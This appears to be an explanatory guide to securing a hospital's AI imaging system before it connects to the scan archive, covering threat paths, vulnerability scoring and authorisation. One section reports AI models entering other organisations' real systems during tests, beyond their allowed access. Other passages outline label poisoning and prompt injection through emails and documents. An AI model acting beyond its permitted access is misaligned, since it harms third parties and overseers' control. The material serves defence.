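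Attackers can also extract training data through ordinary requests. They may try to find out whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data, or to reconstruct part of a scan. Both methods can exploit the confidence scores that some models return with their answers. In a 2015 experiment that Smith and Ingram cite, researchers recovered recognisable faces from a face recognition model. ATLAS rates both methods only as Feasible. It rates its broader entry for taking information through requests as Realized, but that entry also covers imitating models, so a reviewer who read only the broader entry would overestimate the evidence for these two methods. The hospital can reduce the risk by returning outlines without scores. An intruder would probably find it easier to copy the hospital's scans from the dataset store.

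An attacker who wants to cause an error with a crafted input has to control something the model will read. One method is to calculate small changes to an image that a person would hardly notice but that alter the model's answer. This also requires a copy of the model, a similar model to practise on, or permission to send many trial requests. ATLAS rates these calculated methods as Demonstrated. It reserves Realized for manual changes made by trial and error, and for the general aim of evading a model, which includes fooling a face check with a fake video. An attacker who wanted the hospital's model to miss a nodule would have to alter the scan before the model received it. Anyone who could do that in the archive could probably also change the scan the doctor sees.

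### Which threats to examine first

Security specialists disagree about how much of a review should go to these five threats. Smith and Ingram think ordinary intrusion is often more practical for someone who already has access. They rely on a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, *"Real attackers don't compute gradients"*, rather than on their own measurements. The title refers to the calculations used to craft deceptive inputs.

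The incidents of 2026 fit this view. Attackers got into marimo, MLflow, Langflow and LiteLLM through missing logins, default keys and other familiar mistakes. But most of that evidence comes from decoy servers and from break-ins that somebody noticed. An attack that makes a model's answers slightly worse may leave nothing for an investigator to find, so such attacks could be more common than the recorded incidents indicate.

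Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that testing only for break-ins is no longer enough, because an attacker can misuse some AI systems through the documents, images and messages they are meant to accept. Bahmad similarly argues that a team can check everything users type and everything the model answers, and still miss an attack that arrives in a retrieved document. Neither source measures how often such attacks happen, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues concede that ordinary intrusion will remain the most important route of attack on many systems.

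The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different systems in mind. An outsider who wants to feed the hospital's imaging model a doctored scan first has to break in somewhere, and can then do simpler and more profitable things. But an outsider can mislead an assistant that reads incoming email just by sending an email. Smith and Ingram themselves warn that an agent with too much freedom can turn a malicious request into a break-in.

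Bahmad suggests, as a rule of thumb, that reviewers treat a system as a language-model system if free text steers its behaviour, and as a conventional one if it turns fixed kinds of input into a score or category. This rule is helpful but leaves out who supplies the input. A spam filter is conventional by this rule, yet spammers send it new material every day and want it to fail.

| Kind of system | What an outsider can feed it | What to examine first |
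| --- | --- | --- |
| Imaging model that reads scans from the hospital's own archive | Nothing, without breaking in | Logins, keys and network access |
| Spam filter or malware detector | Any message or file | Crafted inputs, along with ordinary intrusion |
| Assistant that answers questions from documents | Text in any document it searches | Prompt injection, and what the assistant could reveal |
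| Agent that sends email or runs commands | Text in anything it reads | Prompt injection, and every action the agent can take |

Reviewers still need to check the logins of the last two. An attacker who finds an open management page does not need prompt injection, and finding one takes only a few minutes.

If the hospital later adds a language model that turns the outlines and the referring doctor's letter into a draft report, the system becomes a mixture of two kinds, and Bahmad would apply each kind's checks to the corresponding part. The letter would give attackers a new way in because it comes from outside the hospital.

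### Two paths through the hospital's system

A threat matters most when it forms part of a complete path, where each step gives the attacker what they need for the next. Reviewers can trace paths forwards from an attacker's starting point or backwards from something valuable, such as an archive. Working backwards is often quicker because only a few machines and accounts can reach the archive.

One path leads from the labelling server to patients' scans, if the hospital grants the group's request and connects all six parts to the archive:

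1. An attacker takes over an office computer, for instance through a malicious email attachment.
2. From that computer, the attacker contacts the labelling server and gains control of it, either because the login is off or through a flaw in the software.
3. On the server, the attacker finds the key that it uses to fetch scans from the archive.
4. With that key, the attacker copies fifteen years of scans.

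The group should install the latest version of MONAI Label, turn on the login and admit only the specialists' computers, since each of these would make the second step harder. But someone who found a new flaw and took over a specialist's computer could still use the path.

Removing the labelling server's access to the archive cuts this path. The archive's staff can instead send the chest scans the group needs to the dataset store, with names removed, and set the archive to refuse all connections from the labelling server. An intruder could still copy the scans in the store, which would be serious, but could not reach the archive from the labelling server. The radiologists would lose only the convenience of opening any scan they like while labelling.

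The reviewers must then look for ways around the cut. The group also wants staff to sign in with their hospital accounts. If radiologists type their passwords into the labelling server, an intruder who controls it could record one and use it to open the archive directly. To prevent this, the server should send users to the hospital's central login page, so that it never receives their passwords. The notebook server also must not hold a key to the archive.

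The second path leads from altered labels to a faulty model, and the attacker doesn't need to run any code:

1. Someone uses a stolen radiologist's account, or an open labelling server, to erase the outlines of small nodules.
2. The labelling server saves the changes in the dataset store.
3. The weekly training job learns from them that small nodules are normal tissue.
4. The serving machine loads the new model, and doctors see scans on which small nodules have no outline.

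Most of the checks described so far would not catch this. The model file contains no hidden code. Its hash is correct, because the hospital's own training job produced the file and nobody has changed it since. A scan for known flaws would find nothing.

To block this path, the group can have the training job read only outlines that a second radiologist has approved, from a copy that the labelling server can't change. An attacker would then need more than a single stolen account. The second radiologist only has to check outlines added or changed since the previous week, which keeps the work manageable, but someone also has to review the existing outlines once before the rule starts.

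Testing each new model on a fixed set of scans is a good additional safeguard, though it is less certain to block an attack. A model that misses many small nodules would probably fail, but one that misses a single rare type might pass unless the test set contained enough examples of it.

If the group discovers altered labels later, correcting them won't repair the model. MITRE ATLAS notes that the effects can persist after the poisoned data is removed. The group would have to go back to a version from before the first change and retrain from there. It can do this only if the server recorded who changed which outline and when. The lack of such a record, listed in the STRIDE table, is therefore worth fixing even though it would not let anyone in.

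Both paths go through the labelling server, so stronger access controls there would hinder both attackers. Security teams look for such shared steps in large systems too. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research group, used ATLAS to map attacks involving the AI agent OpenClaw and find the techniques the attackers depended on. In the hospital's case, a control on the shared step is a second layer of protection, since the two cuts would still work if an attacker got past it.

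### The system itself as a threat

The list of possible attackers should include the AI system itself. An agent can cause harm without an outsider's help if it pursues a task with more access than its owners intended. The people who set up its environment may wrongly believe that it can't reach anything important.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during the company's own tests. The models were taking part in security exercises that an outside partner had built. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environments connected. Anthropic also faults the models' behaviour, but believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

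An environment left open by mistake can look exactly like a closed one to the people running it. Anthropic didn't find one of the four incidents, from January 2026, until August, after a first search of its records had missed it. The company acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation.

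The hospital's imaging model can't take actions of this kind, but the hospital relies on isolation in at least two places. Reviewers load downloaded models on a machine that supposedly has no network access, and the group describes its laboratory network as separate. A drawing or firewall rule doesn't prove that either is isolated, so someone has to try to connect from inside each one to a harmless test page on the internet and to a test machine on the hospital network, and confirm that both attempts fail. They should repeat the test before each use of the isolated machine and after any change to either network, because one new cable or setting can undo the isolation unnoticed.

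## How are weaknesses tested for and ranked?

Now that the hospital's reviewers know what the system contains and which paths an attacker might take through it, they test it for weaknesses. They will probably find more than the group can repair at once, so they also have to decide which to fix first.

### What each test finds

| Test | What it finds | What it misses | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
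| Scan for known flaws | Installed versions with a published flaw | Zero-days, missing logins and software the scanner doesn't recognise | Minutes or hours of machine time, then time to sort out false alarms |
| Configuration check | Missing logins, default passwords, open ports and excessive permissions | Mistakes in a program's code | A few hours of a technician's time, less once a script does it |
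| Code review | Mistakes in the code, including ones nobody has reported | Unsafe settings on the running machine, and flaws in libraries nobody reads | Days or weeks of a specialist's time |
| Penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in | Weaknesses that work together, and how far they lead | Anything the tester doesn't try in the time available | Days or weeks of a specialist's time, and some risk of disrupting services |
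| AI-assisted search | New flaws in code or in running services | An unknown share of the flaws | Computing time, and people to check each report |

A scan for known flaws can find only those on the list it uses. On 5 October 2026 at least 1,983 CVE numbers had a public notice but no record in the official CVE list, according to Empirical Security, a company that analyses vulnerability data. A tool that reads only that list would have missed all of them.

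Scanners can also miss a flaw because they check the wrong part of a system. In November 2026, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in the Java runtime, the program that runs Java software. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, points out that scanners that check a project's libraries won't find it, because the runtime isn't a library. A scanner that recognises the runtime can raise a false alarm, since the flaw affects only servers with certain processors.

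A clean scan means that the scanner recognised no version with a published flaw. It does not rule out zero-days, which are not yet on any list, or missing login requirements, which usually come from a setting and have no CVE. The attackers of the MONAI Label server exploited both.

Unsafe settings and weak passwords cause a large share of real break-ins. Mondoo's *State of Vulnerabilities 2026* (2026) cites Google figures in which unsafe settings accounted for 29.4% of cloud incidents and weak credentials for 47.1%. The proportions may differ on a hospital's own machines, but a configuration check is cheap enough to do first, and it avoids paying a penetration tester to find basic faults such as a server with no login.

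The tester's time is better spent on the paths in the threat model. For example, the tester could start from an office computer, try to take over a copy of the labelling server, and check whether any key on it opens the archive. No other test in the table checks this directly.

AI-assisted searches now find flaws faster than people can process them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had reported more than 23,000 findings by mid-2026, but only 126 had become published CVEs. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the number of published CVEs at 442 by 9 November. Someone has to confirm each finding and give the software's makers time to fix it, so the gap doesn't show that the other findings were false. A hospital would face the same work on a smaller scale, but an AI-assisted search may be the only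 review that the group's own scripts ever get, since no outside researcher is looking at them.

### How a CVSS score is built up

A CVSS base score in version 3.1, which is still in wide use, comes from eight ratings. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to take some action for it to work. Three describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, scope, describes whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

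Each rating has a fixed number. For a flaw whose damage stays within the component, the formulas are:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × location × complexity × privileges × user action

C, I and A stand for the three kinds of harm, and each is 0.56 if the harm is high, 0.22 if low and 0 if there is none. The score is the sum of the two results, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. (If the impact is zero, so is the score.)

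If an attacker can exploit a flaw over the network, easily, with no account and no help from a user, the four exploitability values are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which give an exploitability score of 3.89. If the flaw also causes high harm of all three kinds, the impact score is 5.87. The two scores add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, the same score as the MONAI Label flaw.

If an attacker must already have access to the machine, a flaw's attack vector value in CVSS falls from 0.85 to 0.55, but its overall score falls only to 8.4 out of 10. A reviewer who sorts findings by CVSS score would still put the flaw near the top, even on a server where only the administrator can log in.

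People also disagree about the ratings. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 06/13/2026* (2026) records a local flaw for which VulnCheck assumed the attacker needed no privileges, while NIST assumed the attacker needed low privileges. That difference alone lowers the score of an otherwise worst-case local flaw from 8.4 to 7.8. An institution can adjust a published CVSS score to its own circumstances, but it has to do so itself.

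### What EPSS predicts, with a worked example

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a CVE somewhere in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes new scores daily. According to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), the model uses the flaw's description and age along with reports of attackers' activity.

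Each score comes with a percentile, which is easy to confuse with the probability of exploitation. GitHub (2024) gives the example of a flaw with a 90.534% chance of exploitation and a percentile of 95, meaning that 95% of other flaws have a lower chance. Because most flaws have very low scores, a flaw can have a high percentile and still be unlikely to be exploited.

Suppose a scan of the hospital's system reports forty flaws, each with an EPSS score of 1%. If they are independent, the chance that attackers exploit none of them in the next 30 days is 0.99 multiplied by itself forty times. The chance that they exploit at least one is therefore:

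1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33, or 33%

If an attacker can reach only four of the forty over the network, the figure for those four is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 4%.

Neither number is the chance that someone breaks into this system. EPSS counts exploitation anywhere in the world, so the 33% includes the chance of attacks elsewhere, such as on a shop in another country. To estimate the hospital's own risk, the reviewers would also need to know how likely an attacker is to try this system, whether the flaw can be exploited with the system's settings, and whether other protections would stop the attack. Nobody has reliable figures for these. The calculation also leaves out every weakness without a CVE, such as a server with no login.

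Independence is doubtful too, since attackers often add exploits for several flaws in the same product to their tools at once. Without that assumption, the figure for the forty flaws could be anywhere from 1%, if attackers exploit all of them or none, to 40%, if they never exploit more than one. The comparison still shows how much of the list concerns flaws that an outsider can't reach directly.

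### What a KEV listing means

A listing in CISA's KEV catalogue means that CISA has evidence of real attacks, which is stronger than any prediction. However, *Ties at the Top* (2026) warns that the listing date can't be used as the date the attacks began.

Absence from CISA's catalogue is weak evidence of safety. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws, and Garrity found only 12 of them in the catalogue. In a November case that concerns hospitals directly, attackers began exploiting five new flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for patients' records, within 24 hours after the flaws received CVE numbers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days, but that CISA's catalogue still contained no OpenEMR flaw on 4 December. Reviewers can check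 both CISA's catalogue and VulnCheck's broader list for free.

### From scores to a decision

SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, replaces the score with a series of questions that lead to an action. In the version for organisations that run other people's software, the reviewer asks:

1. Is there no known exploit, a public demonstration of one, or active exploitation?
2. Is the system's exposure small, controlled or open?
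3. Can an attacker automate the attack?
4. How badly would it affect people's safety and the organisation's work?

The answers lead to one of four results: defer, repair on schedule, repair ahead of schedule, or repair immediately. If attackers are actively exploiting a flaw, can automate the attack and can reach an open system on which patients' lives depend, the result is "immediate". If nobody has an exploit, few people can reach the system, the attack can't be automated and it would do little harm, the repair can wait. The method is designed to let two hospitals reach different results for the same CVE.

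On 10 June 2026 CISA made a simplified form of this approach compulsory for US federal civilian agencies. Its directive, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), asks four yes-or-no questions. Is the machine publicly exposed? Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? Can an attacker automate every step? Would the attacker gain total control? CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE, so the agency has to work out only the first. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), from a company that sells vulnerability scanners, explains the deadlines for the 16 possible combinations, including these:

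| Combination | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| In the KEV catalogue, total control | Three days, with a check for signs of a break-in |
| Not in the catalogue, but exposed, automatable and total control | Three days |
| In the catalogue, but not exposed, not automatable and partial control | 14 days |
| Not in the catalogue and not exposed, but automatable, with partial control | 60 days |
| None of the four conditions applies | The next system upgrade |

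The first question can mislead a university, because the directive counts a machine as exposed only if people outside the organisation's network can reach it. A server open to 20,000 students on its internal network would count as unexposed, although an attacker could reach it by compromising one student's laptop. SSVC's three levels of exposure suit such a network better.

### How well the scores pick out exploited flaws

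Researchers judge a ranking of flaws by its coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that were marked urgent, and efficiency is the share of flaws marked urgent that attackers exploit. Marking every flaw as urgent gives perfect coverage but very poor efficiency.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared how CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's own index rank flaws in Microsoft products. Only five of the 600 flaws appeared in all four systems' top 100, according to *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026). Four random lists of 100 would share about half a flaw on average, so the systems agree slightly more than they would by chance.

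Of the 13 flaws in that comparison with known exploitation, 12 had CVSS scores above 7, while most had low EPSS scores. This is weak evidence in favor of CVSS, because 13 is a tiny sample and CVSS also gives high scores to many flaws that nobody exploits. A low EPSS score for an exploited flaw isn't necessarily a mistake. If 1,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of being exploited, attackers should exploit about ten of them, and all ten will have had a score of 1%.

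Ignoring every flaw that scores below a cut-off is risky because attackers exploit some of them. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* describes a test on 28,377 flaws in which an EPSS cut-off of 8.8% caught only 48.89% of the exploited ones. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* reports that 275 flaws in the KEV catalogue (22.4%) had no EPSS score before their exploitation became known. EPSS covers only published CVEs, so it gives no warning of zero-days.

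The developers of EPSS report much better results. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* (2026) gives version 5 a score of 0.633 in May 2026, against 0.514 for version 4, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 flaws every month, while the critics' figures imply that the KEV catalogue held only about 1,230. EPSS may predict the larger set of attacks well and still miss many of the flaws that CISA lists.

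Another problem is that EPSS gives a lot of weight to published exploit code without checking that the code works (*FORGE*, 2026). VulnCheck (2026) found more than 14,000 exploits for 2025 CVEs. Many of the exploits were AI-generated and useless, and only 1% of 2025 CVEs had been exploited by the end of that year.

For a single system, the evidence supports using the scores to sort a long list and then considering reachability and consequences by hand. Suppose the hospital's tests reveal four problems:

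| Order | Finding | CVSS | Who can use it | What they would gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | MONAI Label 0.8.5, with its login off | 9.8, in the KEV catalogue | Any machine on the laboratory network | The scans, and a route to the archive after connection |
| 2 | The student's notebook server answers without a login | None | Any machine on the laboratory network | The whole dataset store |
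| 3 | The serving machine's key can replace the model | None | Anyone who takes over that machine | Control of the outlines that doctors see |
| 4 | Old image library in the training job | 8.8, not in the catalogue | Someone who can add a crafted file to the dataset | Control of the training machine |

A list sorted by CVSS score would put the image library second and omit the notebook server and the key. The library still needs an update, especially because an attacker could use the labelling server to add the crafted file. Fixing the first finding makes the fourth harder to exploit.

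### More flaws, but few more attacks

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November, about 316 a day. Cornelißen cites another count of 97,664 as of the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws.

Exploitation has grown much more slowly than the number of published CVEs. VulnCheck's exploited share, about 1.4%, is the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in a period, whatever their age, divided by the number of CVEs published in that period. It is therefore not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used. The figure fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, mainly because the number of CVEs rose. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, deliberately avoids dividing the two counts, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

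Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of CVEs rose by 45%. Twenty-eight of the exploited flaws were in AI products. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in earlier periods. Flaws found with AI were no more dangerous than others. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

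Google's analysts counted 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They attribute the increase to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already have a fix, rather than to a surge in zero-days.

### Thirteen hours

In April 2026 an attacker tried to exploit a flaw in LMDeploy, Shanghai AI Laboratory's software for running AI models, 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published the security notice. LMDeploy fetched any web address that a user gave for an image, a flaw known as server-side request forgery. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an eight-minute session in which the attacker used it to look for cloud keys, databases and management pages. No exploit code was public, and the flaw wasn't in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

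The target was a decoy that Sysdig had set up after the notice appeared. The case therefore shows how soon an attacker was looking for LMDeploy servers, but no real organisation is known to have lost anything in it. The 13-hour figure also depends on which notice it is counted from. LMDeploy's developers had posted one on their project page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig excludes that notice because people find such pages only if they follow the project.

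Other measures of speed seem to contradict this one. Garrity found a median of 80 days between a CVE's publication and its first known exploitation, down from 120 in 2025. An adviser at the security company Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that the average had fallen from 72 hours to 24. The two companies may be counting different attacks, and a median doesn't show how widely the times vary. In Garrity's data, attackers had exploited 23.43% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, while half took 80 days or longer, and a reviewer can't tell in advance which group a new flaw will fall into.

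### Patch faster, or make fewer things reachable

Repairs take far longer than the fastest attacks. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38%, and took a median of 43 days, according to CISA officials citing Verizon's annual study of breaches (CyberScoop, *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*). Federal agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines, and FedRAMP (2026) requires cloud services that sell to them to adopt matching rules by the same day.

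CISA argues that agencies can fix the worst flaws within three days because they may postpone many others. At one large agency, 1% of the flaws needed repair within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. In a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop, Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that they are achievable today across more than a hundred agencies.

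Patching removes a flaw for every attacker, including one who is already inside the network, and patching faster would prevent many attacks even if it can't prevent the earliest. Half of the exploited flaws in Garrity's data had no known attack for at least 80 days, so an institution that installs fixes within two weeks would patch at least that half before the first known attack. But faster patching doesn't help when there is no fix, as with LMCache in October, and it increases the risk from a poisoned update.

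Closing off a server also protects against unreported flaws, missing logins and weak passwords. In July 2026 AI agents got into 85 accounts on Taiwanese government systems. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) attributes the campaign to weak passwords, unsafe settings and exposed management pages rather than to any single CVE. Tenable sells products for finding exposed systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the MONAI Label and marimo attacks support it. In the LMDeploy case, Sysdig recommends letting a serving machine connect out only to the few places it needs, which would have limited what the attacker could find even on an unpatched server.

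A system behind a firewall still has users, and an attacker who takes over a user's computer gets the same access. Firewall exceptions also accumulate over the years. CISA's rules often give a server behind a firewall a longer patching deadline, so its owner may leave it unpatched until an intruder reaches it from inside the network.

Before a system is connected, reviewers should usually reduce access to it first, then fix individual flaws. They can reduce access once for all forty flaws in the example, without waiting for a supplier, and no users yet depend on the connections they remove. If an institution then needs two weeks to test and install a fix, the wait is less risky when only six workstations can reach the server than when the whole campus can.

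## When is the system ready to connect?

An AI system is ready to connect once a named official has seen the evidence and accepted the residual risk in writing. Residual risk is what remains after the planned protections are in place. The official's decision, called an authorisation to operate, can cover only some of the requested links.

### Who decides, and on what papers

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* gives the decision to an authorising official, usually a senior manager who controls the system's budget or is responsible for the work it supports. A deputy may prepare everything, but only the official can accept the risk and sign. NIST also tells organisations to avoid conflicts of interest when one person holds several roles in the process. The head of the hospital group's project would be a poor choice, because the project benefits from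 the connection while much of the risk falls on the patients whose images are in the archive. The medical director, who is responsible for both the project and the patients, would be better. The official in charge of the archive also has to approve the links to it.

The official needs five papers:

| Paper | What the official should learn from it | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset inventory | What the system contains, and who owns each part | "The research group" as an owner |
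| Findings | What the reviewers tested and what they found | No mention of anything they could not test |
| Repair plan | Who will fix each fault, and by when | The same distant date for every fault |
| Connection agreement | What may pass over each link, and in which direction | A drawing that leaves out the notebook server |
| Statement of residual risk | What could still go wrong, and for whom | The word "low" with no reason |

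The first four come from guidance by NIST, which calls the repair plan a "plan of action and milestones". NIST wants this plan to deal with the most serious faults first and to give a reason for any fault the owner won't fix. The NSA asks institutions to document the threats, their possible impact and the acceptance of risk, but doesn't prescribe a form. A separate page on residual risk is worth writing because a busy official may read little else. It should use plain terms, such as "Someone who finds a new flaw in the labelling server could copy the chest scans in the dataset store, but could not reach the archive."

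### Refusal, conditional approval and full authorisation

Under NIST's framework, the official refuses to authorize a system if its risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately. A new system then stays off, and one already running has to shut down. The official or the deputy works with the owner to revise the repair plan, so a refusal often leads to a second application.

Under NIST guidance, every authorisation comes with terms and normally an end date, so conditional approval is not a separate category. The authorising official can set strict terms and a short period, for instance to try out a system in real use before all its protections are complete. The terms might limit the number of users, the hours of use or the functions available, or require extra logging.

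A full authorisation covers the planned users and functions for a longer period. The official can shorten that period at any time, or withdraw the authorisation if the owner breaks its terms. NIST gives the example of an owner who lets the monitoring lapse.

### Faults that should stop a connection

NIST leaves each official to judge which risks are acceptable. That suits an experienced agency, but a hospital's medical director may have to decide about an AI system for the first time, under pressure from colleagues who want to use it. A short list of faults that always lead to refusal makes the decision easier. The list below is a synthesis of official guidance and the attacks of 2026, not an official standard:

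| Fault | Support in the guidance | What the synthesis adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A service that runs code has no login | The NSA recommends checking the identity and permissions of anyone who uses an exposed interface | Refusal even if the service is behind a firewall |
| Attackers could reach a flaw in the KEV catalogue | CISA gives federal agencies as little as three days to repair such flaws | Refusal before connection, and a definition of "reach" that includes office computers |
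| A part of the system has no known owner | NIST relies on the owner to carry out the official's conditions, and SP 800-47 relies on the owner to cut the link in an emergency | Refusal until somebody accepts the job |
| Nobody has tested the system's isolation | SP 800-47 recommends testing the protections before switching on a link | Treating an untested barrier as if it did not exist |

All four can do serious harm, and most are easy to fix. Turning on a login may take an afternoon and finding an owner a few phone calls, so the official loses little by insisting on the fixes.

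A KEV flaw that has no fix is harder to handle. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, lets providers block such a flaw so that attackers either can't reach it over the internet or can't automate the attack. A hospital could do the same by switching off the vulnerable function, provided a reviewer confirms from an office computer that the block works.

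Attackers may also have used the flaw already. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the timetable that CISA recommends to agencies in the most urgent cases. Within 24 hours of the flaw's listing, staff save the evidence in the machine's memory and then install the fix. They look for signs of a break-in during the second day and report by the end of the third. Staff save the memory first because a restart erases it, so a researcher who updates MONAI Label as soon as a warning arrives could destroy the only trace of an intruder.

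The official can accept many other faults for a stated time. Accepting a fault is reasonable if an attacker would need several steps to use it, a temporary protection limits the damage, and a named person has agreed to fix it by a certain date. An outdated library on a machine with no route to the archive might qualify. Some risks, such as a backdoor that no detector can rule out, will never have a repair date. For these, the official has to rely on a permanent protection and reconsider the risk at every renewal.

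### Six protections and how to test them

**A separate network segment** is a part of the network with its own firewall, which admits only listed connections. The hospital could put the serving machine in one segment and the notebook server, dataset store and training job in another. An intruder on the notebook server would then have to get through another firewall to reach the serving machine, the only one that writes to the archive.

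**A proxy requires the institution's login** for every service that people open in a browser. The NSA recommends a login with a second proof of identity that a fake login page can't capture, such as a hardware key.

**Outbound access** is blocked except to listed destinations. The hospital's list could contain only the archive's receiving address, the internal package store and the log server.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key is useful, but narrow permissions matter more. Short-lived credentials would not have stopped the marimo intruder, who reached a gateway in eight seconds. The NSA recommends software that limits and monitors the use of credentials but does not say how long a key should last.

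**Logging** should cover the model's inputs, outputs and errors, according to the NSA. For a hospital, the inputs are patients' scans, so the log should hold a reference number for each scan instead of the image. The NSA also recommends backing up the logs where nobody can change them.

Staff should be able to disconnect the system within minutes. The NSA recommends having a way to cut all incoming connections in a major incident. An intruder may also have opened an outgoing connection, so the hospital's switch should cut connections in both directions and end open sessions. Staff should leave the machine running to preserve its memory.

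Reviewers test each protection from the AI system itself and from elsewhere, such as an office computer and the public internet.

| Protection | Test from inside the AI system | Test from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network segment | Try to reach a test machine on the office network, which should fail | Try every port from an office computer; only the proxy should answer |
| Proxy and login | Try to open the registry from a notebook without going through the proxy | Try each service with no account, then with a hospital account that has no role in the project |
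| Outbound limits | Try an unlisted test site by name and by numerical address, and try to look up its name | Check at the hospital's outer firewall that none of the attempts got out |
| Short-lived credentials | Copy a test key, wait until it expires and try it again | Try a valid test key from an office computer, which the service should refuse |
| Logging | Try to delete the record of a test | Look for every test in the security team's copy of the log |
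| Disconnection | Start a long transfer and confirm that it stops | Measure the time from the telephone call to the end of the last connection |

The reviewer should pair every test that should fail with one that should succeed. If a notebook can't reach the test machine, the firewall may be working, or the test machine may be switched off. The reviewer can find out which by trying to reach the same machine from somewhere the firewall allows.

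### Connecting in stages

Even good tests miss problems that appear only in real use. Dempsey and colleagues recommend watching a new link closely for an agreed period, reading its logs often and noting what kinds of help users ask for. Many calls about failed logins, for example, may mean that users are about to look for a way around the proxy.

The hospital can limit the harm from a mistake by opening the links gradually. These durations are suggestions:

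| Stage | What happens | Shortest duration | Condition for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rehearsal | The system exchanges invented scans with a copy of the archive's software | One week | Every test passes, and staff can disconnect the system within five minutes |
| Silent running | Real chest scans arrive, but no doctor sees the outlines | Two weeks | Staff can explain every connection in the logs |
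| Small group | Three radiologists see the outlines in the archive | Four weeks | No serious security fault is open, and the radiologists are satisfied with the outlines |
| Normal use | All radiologists see the outlines | Until the authorisation ends | |

During silent running, an attacker who controlled the serving machine could copy incoming scans but could not mislead a doctor. The hospital can return to an earlier stage at any time if it has kept the previous model and software version. This is one reason the NSA tells institutions to prepare for a quick return to the last working state.

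### The hospital's decision

The medical director receives the papers on 11 December 2026 and refuses the group's request to connect all six parts. The labelling server has no login and has a flaw listed in the KEV catalogue. The student's notebook server also has no login, and nobody has tested whether the laboratory network is separate.

The director also decides which links the group may have once it has made repairs:

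| Link | Decision | Reason or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Archive to serving machine | Approved | The archive sends new chest scans; the serving machine cannot search the archive |
| Serving machine to archive | Approved from the small-group stage | Its key can add outlines but cannot change or delete anything |
| Archive to dataset store | Approved | The archive's staff send chest scans with names removed |
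| Labelling server to archive | Refused | It would give an intruder a route to fifteen years of scans |
| Notebook server to archive | Refused | Its users can run any code |
| Training job and registry to archive | Refused | Neither needs it |
| Any part to the login directory | Refused | Staff use the hospital's central login page, through the proxy |

The group loses very little. New scans still arrive automatically, staff still use their hospital accounts, and doctors still see the outlines beside the original images. The outlines appear in the archive, so the radiologists' workstations no longer need to connect to the serving machine, and the firewall can block them too.

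The group has until 15 January 2027 to do the following:

- Save the evidence on the labelling server, look for signs of a break-in, install MONAI Label 0.8.8 or later and turn on its login.
- Move the student's notebooks to a managed server and shut down the second notebook server.
- Replace the serving machine's registry key with one that can only read models and expires daily.
- Rebuild the serving container from a complete list of libraries.
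- Have a second radiologist review the existing outlines, then train the model that will go into use.
- Set up the six protections and complete the rehearsal.

The outlines need a review, and the model needs fresh training, because anyone on the laboratory network could have altered the outlines.

The director accepts two risks. The first is the old image library in the training job, which may stay until 29 January because an update could change the training results and the group needs time to compare them. Until then, only files from the archive's staff and the repaired labelling server may enter the dataset store. The second is that the public model could contain a backdoor that nobody can find, so radiologists must read each original scan before they look at the outline.

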